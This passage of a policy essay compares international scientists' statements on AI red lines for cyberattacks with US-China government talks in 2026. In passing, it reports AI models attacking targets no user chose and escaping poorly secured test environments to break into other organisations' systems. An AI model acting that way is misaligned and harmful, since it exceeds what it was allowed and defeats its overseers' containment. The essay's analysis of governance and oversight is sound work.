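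5. Information sharing. Governments and industry should exchange signs of AI-enabled attacks, including across borders, and disclose vulnerabilities. The signatories also welcomed cooperation between developers and Interpol.
6. Long-term resilience. Public money should help to modernise old systems, translate code into programming languages that rule out common memory errors, and pay for mathematical proofs that important software works as intended.

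### From banning the capability to controlling access

The London statement does not use the term "red line", and its signatories did not present it as a revision of the Beijing one. Even so, there seems to be a large change between the two texts. The Beijing signatories wrote that no system should be able to carry out ruinous cyberattacks autonomously. The London signatories assumed that some systems could do work of this kind, and most of their proposals for the models themselves concern who may use them and when.

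They also changed what they were trying to prevent. The London text is broader because "AI-enabled" attacks include those in which a person does much of the work, whereas the Beijing line covers only attacks that a system carries out by itself. But the London forecast concerns non-state actors and leaves aside governments' use of the same models, while the Beijing line exempts nobody. The threshold for harm also rose. Serious financial loss was enough to breach the Beijing line, but in London the signatories accepted that "some damage is now likely" and hoped to keep it below "societal-scale".

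The three meetings arguably abandoned the line. The Venice thresholds were warnings that a red line lay ahead. The London thresholds trigger tests and delays, but the signatories named no level of cyber ability at which a developer must stop. They did write that delays are "not necessarily permanent", which implies some might be. An indefinite delay would keep a model from the public, but the developer would still have a system with the forbidden ability.

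The defence of the London approach is that the capability is dual-use. A model that finds a flaw in a hospital's software is useful to the hospital and to a criminal, and nobody knows how to train a model that can do this only for the hospital. A ban on the capability would therefore also take it away from defenders. In August 2026 OpenAI and more than 100 other companies and organisations took this position in an open letter. According to The Irish Times' *Tech giants warn that window to defend against AI attacks is narrowing* (2026), they urged AI developers to provide their best models to organisations such as hospitals and infrastructure providers. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026) quotes their argument that AI gives defenders new ways to fix weaknesses "that have accumulated for years". The argument does not depend on the motives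 of the signatories, some of whom had a commercial interest in this remedy because they sell these models or security services.

How much early access helps depends on how quickly defenders can act. If open-weight models stay about seven months behind the leading closed ones, defenders who receive a new closed model on its first day have roughly seven months to find and repair flaws before anyone can download an equally capable one. A large software company may manage that, but a water utility with decades-old control equipment may need longer because it has to install each repair without interrupting the supply. Some of the targets that the London signatories were most worried about could therefore benefit least from early access.

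Access controls have other weaknesses. Attackers can get past identity checks by using illegally resold access, which the NCSC has reported. Identity checks also don't help when a model attacks a target that no user chose, as happened to Hugging Face. The Beijing line covers such an attack if the harm is great enough. The London signatories mentioned loss of control over autonomous systems only as one of the "risks ahead".

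The London statement looks like a defensible retreat from the line the Beijing signatories wrote. By April 2026, enforcing the ban would have meant withdrawing models that defenders needed, and the signatories had no way to make attackers give up theirs. But they could have kept an upper limit alongside the access controls, such as a rule that no developer should release a model able to shut down a well-defended power grid without human help. Without a limit like this, governments and developers would have to decide how much cyber ability is too much each time a stronger model appears.

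### The forecast so far

The London forecast runs until April 2027, so it was still open in early December 2026. It will be hard to score because the signatories did not specify which "state-level" capabilities they meant.

The evidence on capability mostly supports them. If open-weight models lag by seven months, they should have matched Mythos Preview's April results around November. Whether taking over a weakly defended network counts as state-level is debatable, and open-weight models may not match the models that succeeded on AISI's hardest range until well into 2027.

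There is less evidence that unskilled attackers have gained new capabilities, and the NCSC's view that the tools add none counts against the forecast for now. The signatories also expected "significant damage" within the year, but neither the British cases nor the FBI's December warning is yet clear evidence of it. An attack that closes a hospital or blacks out a city would settle much of the argument, but the forecast was about access to capabilities, so it could come true without such an attack.

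Governments have taken up parts of the programme. In July 2026 the chair's statement of the World Artificial Intelligence Conference (2026) in Shanghai acknowledged that advances in frontier AI could threaten critical infrastructure. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, reports that the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called in September for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body, which is close to what the Venice signatories had proposed two years earlier. The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), from November, is a diplomatic statement about shared responsibility, not the legal compact the London signatories wanted. The London signatories had also given the United States and China particular responsibility for coordination, but the two were moving further apart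 by summer 2026, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026).

Tsinghua University counted five dialogues in June 2026, and a sixth does not appear to have taken place by early December. It would not be overdue, since more than ten months passed between Venice and Shanghai and more than eight between Shanghai and London.

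## How Chinese and Western scientists and governments framed the line

Chinese and Western signatories describe the dangers of AI in much the same terms. Their sharpest disagreement, over open-weight models, is among the Chinese experts. The US and Chinese governments are further apart. Both want to keep powerful AI away from criminals and terrorists, but they accuse each other of hacking, and none of the AI agreements they announced in 2026 is known to cover cyberattacks.

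### The Chinese and English texts

The Chinese title of the Beijing statement, which AI Safety in China translates as "Beijing AI Safety International Consensus", omits the "red lines" of the English title. The omission is weak evidence of Chinese discomfort with the term. Two weeks after the meeting, Zhang HongJiang, one of the signatories, publicly called for keeping AI from crossing red lines.

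Tsinghua AIR published the English original of the 2026 London statement together with the official Chinese translation, so the wording can be compared more closely. Several passages are stronger in one language than in the other.

| English original | Chinese version, translated back |
|---|---|
| "trillions of dollars" at stake | hundreds of billions of dollars |
| "millions of lives" at stake | tens of millions of lives |
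| "Some damage is now likely" | some damage is now hard to avoid |
| "significant damage is likely in the coming year" | major damage is possible in the coming year |

The Chinese figures make the economic stakes about ten times smaller and the human stakes about ten times larger than the English figures do. The Chinese also states one forecast more firmly and the other more weakly. These differences have no obvious motive. A slip is the most likely explanation for the figures, because Chinese counts large numbers in units of ten thousand and a hundred million, and changing one character in each figure would make it match the English.

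The difference between the two definitions of a non-state actor could matter more. The English definition covers individuals, criminal groups and other "non-governmental entities" with the intent and capacity to misuse AI. The Chinese one covers people and groups acting without a government's authorisation. A private company that breaks into foreign networks under contract to an intelligence agency would fit the English definition because it is non-governmental, but not the Chinese one, because it has a government's authorisation. The signatories may not have noticed this discrepancy, but if a treaty contained it, each side would be tempted to rely on the version that suited it.

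### What the signatories have said separately

In a March 2024 interview, soon after the Beijing meeting, Xue Lan of Tsinghua argued that international rules should concentrate on "bottom lines". Countries that disagree about most of AI policy might still accept these few limits, he said, because they have "obvious common interests" such as not losing control of AI. He compared the rules to those for civil aviation safety, and suggested that national governments could handle the ordinary risks of AI in society.

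The aviation comparison fits the Beijing enforcement plan fairly well. The UN's aviation agency audits how countries supervise their airlines, and the signatories wanted similar audits of each country's AI rules. The comparison fits cyberattacks less well, because many governments want tools for breaking into networks, while none wants unsafe airliners. Xue went further than the joint statement and called for a ban on military uses of AI.

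Other Chinese signatories have compared AI to nuclear technology. Zhang HongJiang pointed out that makers of equipment for nuclear power plants spend 95 per cent of their research and development budgets on safety. Zhang Ya-Qin said in 2023 that, given the choice, humanity might have done best "not to discover dangerous materials like uranium and radium". Western signatories have used language at least as strong. Bengio told the US Senate in 2023 that loss of control could emerge within a few years, and Russell has urged world powers to make sure that highly capable AI is not the last significant event in human history.

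None of these remarks is specifically about cyberattacks. The joint statements are better evidence of agreement on cyberattacks than anything the signatories have said individually, though people who attend such a meeting are more likely than most to agree with each other.

The experts' differences over open-weight models bear most directly on cyberattacks. In March 2024 Xue and Zhang HongJiang supported open-source development, Zhang partly because outsiders can check an open model more easily. Zhang also wanted every future model to have a safety certificate. That month a group of Chinese legal scholars published a draft AI law that would have exempted free open-source models altogether. Two years later Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin joined Bengio and Russell in London, where the signatories wrote that delays were "particularly important for frontier open-weight releases, which are irreversible".

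In a Tsinghua study by Lu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), *非国家行为体滥用人工智能及其对国际安全的影响* ("The misuse of AI by non-state actors and its effect on international security"), Xiao Qian takes a middle position. Xiao, deputy director of the university's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), would restrict models with proven weapons-related or advanced deceptive abilities, but consider open release of models for general reasoning and coding assistance. That division is hard to maintain for cyberattacks, because a model that is very good at finding errors in code is also good at finding ways into a network.

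Access controls, a central proposal of the London signatories, also have critics in China. Dong, another CISS scholar, wrote in August 2026 that access to Anthropic's Mythos had followed geopolitical camps more closely than safety records. Dong argued that terms such as "safety case" had "quietly doubled as tools of industrial policy". The London signatories wanted developers to give "validated defenders" early access but did not settle who would validate them, or whether a Chinese hospital could qualify for an American model. Dong accepts that the risks are real and proposes checks that do not rely on trust, such as tamper-evident records of what a model did.

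An earlier comparison of the two countries also found more common ground than conflict. In 2024, Akash Wasil and Tim Durgin collected public statements by officials and leading experts for *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*. They found concern in both countries about artificial general intelligence, AI that rapidly improves itself and systems escaping human control. Only the Chinese material showed concern about political speech. One Chinese standard required AI services to suspend a user who entered prohibited content three times in a row or five times in a day.

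The comparison is of limited use for the cyberattack line. Wasil and Durgin looked for statements that acknowledged extreme risks, so they could not measure how common such views were, and they described their method as subjective. Their examples of joint statements include the first two IDAIS texts, so the comparison is not independent evidence that the dialogues reflected wider opinion. Only one passage they quote mentions cyber weapons, and it comes from four American senators.

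### State hacking

In July 2026 the Chinese government set out its own rule on cyberattacks. *China's Position Paper on Global Cyber Governance In the Digital Intelligent Age* (2026), from the Ministry of Foreign Affairs, demands that no country sabotage another's critical infrastructure "through cyber means". The ministry's examples include energy, transport, water, finance and the defence industry.

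This ban differs from the Beijing line in almost every respect. It applies to attacks with or without AI, however closely people direct them. But it binds only states, and because it bans only conduct, they can still build any hacking system. The ministry did not mention criminals or terrorists, who were the London signatories' main concern. It asked for global standards for testing the risks of large AI models, which resembles what the scientists want, and warned against "small-circle governance", meaning rules that a few countries write for everyone else.

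The rule against sabotage dates back to at least 2015, when a UN group of experts from 20 governments, including those of China and the United States, agreed that states should not conduct or knowingly support cyber operations that violate their obligations under international law and intentionally damage critical infrastructure or impair its services to the public. The General Assembly endorsed the group's report. The norm is voluntary, and no UN body decides whether a state has broken it.

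The norm against sabotage does not clearly cover Volt Typhoon, a hacking campaign that American officials attribute to the Chinese state. *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes strong evidence that Chinese state-sponsored hackers have entered American energy, water and communications networks and positioned themselves there. They have not caused outages. The Chinese government denies responsibility, but even if it accepted the American account, it could argue that intrusion without damage is not sabotage. The norm also does not obviously cover a second campaign, Salt Typhoon, which was espionage against telephone networks.

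President Donald Trump made the American complaint harder to press. After meeting President Xi Jinping in Beijing in May 2026, he told reporters that Xi had raised American attacks on China, and added, "what they do, we do too". CSIS considered this a notable concession. His remark also suggests why neither government would welcome the Beijing line as written, since it does not exempt intelligence agencies.

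### Common ground on non-state actors

Criminals and terrorists are an easier subject, for three reasons that Zheng Lefeng, a doctoral researcher at CISS, gives in the study by Lu and colleagues. China and the United States face the same threats from such groups, the work is mostly technical and involves little ideology, and the aim is to restrict the most dangerous uses of AI, so neither country has to accept limits on its own development. The third reason is probably the most important, because it removes the suspicion that safety rules are a way to hold a rival back.

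In the same study, Qi Haotian of Peking University doubts that anyone can separate state from non-state activity so neatly. Models, data, cloud services and skilled people move between governments, companies, researchers and individual developers. A hacker may use the same software to work for a ministry and for himself. Lu Chuanying of Tongji University adds that non-state groups could stage false-flag attacks, which make another party look guilty, to wreck trust between states. Such an attack by terrorists could bring two governments close to a crisis even if they agreed completely about terrorists.

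The focus on non-state actors also leaves out two kinds of attacker that the Beijing line can cover: the largest and best-funded hacking groups, which work for states, and AI agents that attack targets no person chose.

### The official talks of 2026

Officials also began with the easier subject, misuse by non-state actors. During the May summit, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two governments would set up a protocol of best practices to keep non-state "bad actors" from exploiting the most powerful models (Lawder 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). By July, according to Quartz (2026), China was seeking technical exchanges rather than political talks.

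The American analysts MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) made a similar recommendation in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. They argued for a modest exchange of technical practices on shared problems such as cybersecurity threats, without negotiating an arms-control-style deal. They wanted to exclude export controls, open-source policy and access to American models from the discussions. This would make a first meeting easier, but it would also leave out Dong's main grievance.

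*What the US-China AI talks are really about* (Stan, 2026) relayed a report that Washington planned to raise AI-directed cyberattacks at the September summit. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described exchanges shortly before the summit as "candid, in-depth and constructive", a standard diplomatic phrase that reveals little.

At the summit, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI in November, as Wu (2026) reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which are nearly identical except that the White House writes "super intelligence" where the Chinese government writes "AI". Neither quoted passage mentions cyberattacks or defines an incident. If an agent that nobody was directing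 broke into a Chinese bank from an American data centre, the channel could help stop Beijing from mistaking the break-in for an American operation, but it would not prevent the break-in.

Bessent said in November that the dialogue had been launched, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". In the same interview, he called American technological leadership the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were using, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

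The Shenzhen understanding is the closest the two governments have come to the Beijing line's limit on AI acting "autonomously". If a large military cyberattack counts as a major military action, a person would have to take part in the decision to launch it. An officer could satisfy that rule simply by approving an attack on a power grid. The rule covers only conduct, so either country could still build a system capable of carrying out the attack alone. Bessent's description is the only account of the agreement in that report, and he did not say whether the agreement extended to cyber operations.

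### The campaign for international red lines

Campaigners took up the scientists' idea in September 2025, when the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025) during the UN General Assembly. It asks governments to agree on red lines, with "robust enforcement mechanisms", by the end of 2026. More than 300 prominent people have signed it, including at least nine of the Beijing signatories, such as Hinton, Bengio, Yao and Xue. People from Western companies that were absent in Beijing also signed, such as OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's chief information security officer, Jason Clinton.

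The organisers offer examples of red lines without endorsing any particular list. The one on cyberattacks would prohibit the "uncontrolled release" of agents able to disrupt critical infrastructure. These would include systems that can carry out every stage of an attack on a well-defended target, or find and exploit unknown flaws faster than defenders can repair them. This wording would allow a developer to build such an agent and keep it under control, whereas under the Beijing line it should not exist. The organisers cite the Beijing statement as a precedent, but for its limit on self-replication.

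No agreement of the kind they demanded appears to exist in early December 2026, less than four weeks before the deadline. The organisers' plan was less ambitious than their public demand. They hoped that by then the General Assembly would pass a resolution inviting negotiations, or a group of willing states would announce talks on a binding treaty. The Paris Declaration of November does not meet either goal.

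After the summer's testing incidents, about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Hinton and Bengio, made a narrower appeal on 13 October 2026. They asked for an international body to set containment standards for AI systems capable of cyberattacks and to keep a registry of serious incidents. They also wanted developers to isolate advanced models from outside networks at first, under independent oversight. Reuters' *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026) reports that six American companies had signed a voluntary safety accord at the White House a month earlier. The scientists considered voluntary commitments insufficient.

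Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign. He has argued that the recent incidents mainly reflect engineering failures, not existential risks from AI. He has a point about the test environments, some of which were poorly secured, and a containment standard is itself an engineering remedy. But a weak barrier explains only how a model got out. To break into another organisation's systems, the model also needed the ability to attack them, which the Beijing line forbids. The incidents can therefore still be evidence on the cyberattack line even if LeCun's diagnosis is right. His dispute with Hinton and Bengio also shows that Western scientists are more divided than the IDAIS signatures suggest.

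### Whether governments listen

Statements from dialogues like IDAIS are not binding, and the objection that the dialogues gather people who are already convinced is only partly fair. LeCun's view was missing from the Beijing list, but Zhang Peng of Zhipu AI signed without having previously voiced much concern. His company, now called Z.ai, has since signed the Global Call as an organisation. AI Safety in China judged that Xue's and Zhang HongJiang's remarks in the weeks around the Beijing meeting were probably the strongest either had made on safety. The meeting may have emboldened them, or they may have attended because their views were already changing.

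The organisers have always said that they want to inform talks between governments, and they have channels through which they could. Officials attended part of the Beijing meeting. Fu Ying, the former vice foreign minister who signed there, was the founding chair of CISS, which does research for China's foreign, science and finance ministries. In February 2026 CISS discussed non-state misuse of AI with the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, in Munich. The London signatories took up the same subject in April, and Bessent announced his protocol on it in May.

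Mythos is a simpler explanation for the governments' concern, though that sequence suggests the scientists may have had some influence. By the time Bessent spoke, the model had exposed serious software flaws that banks were hurrying to repair. Officials in both capitals had reason to worry about criminals using such a tool, whether or not they had read the scientists' work. China's position paper does not cite the dialogues, and neither do the September announcements that ChinaTechNews quotes.
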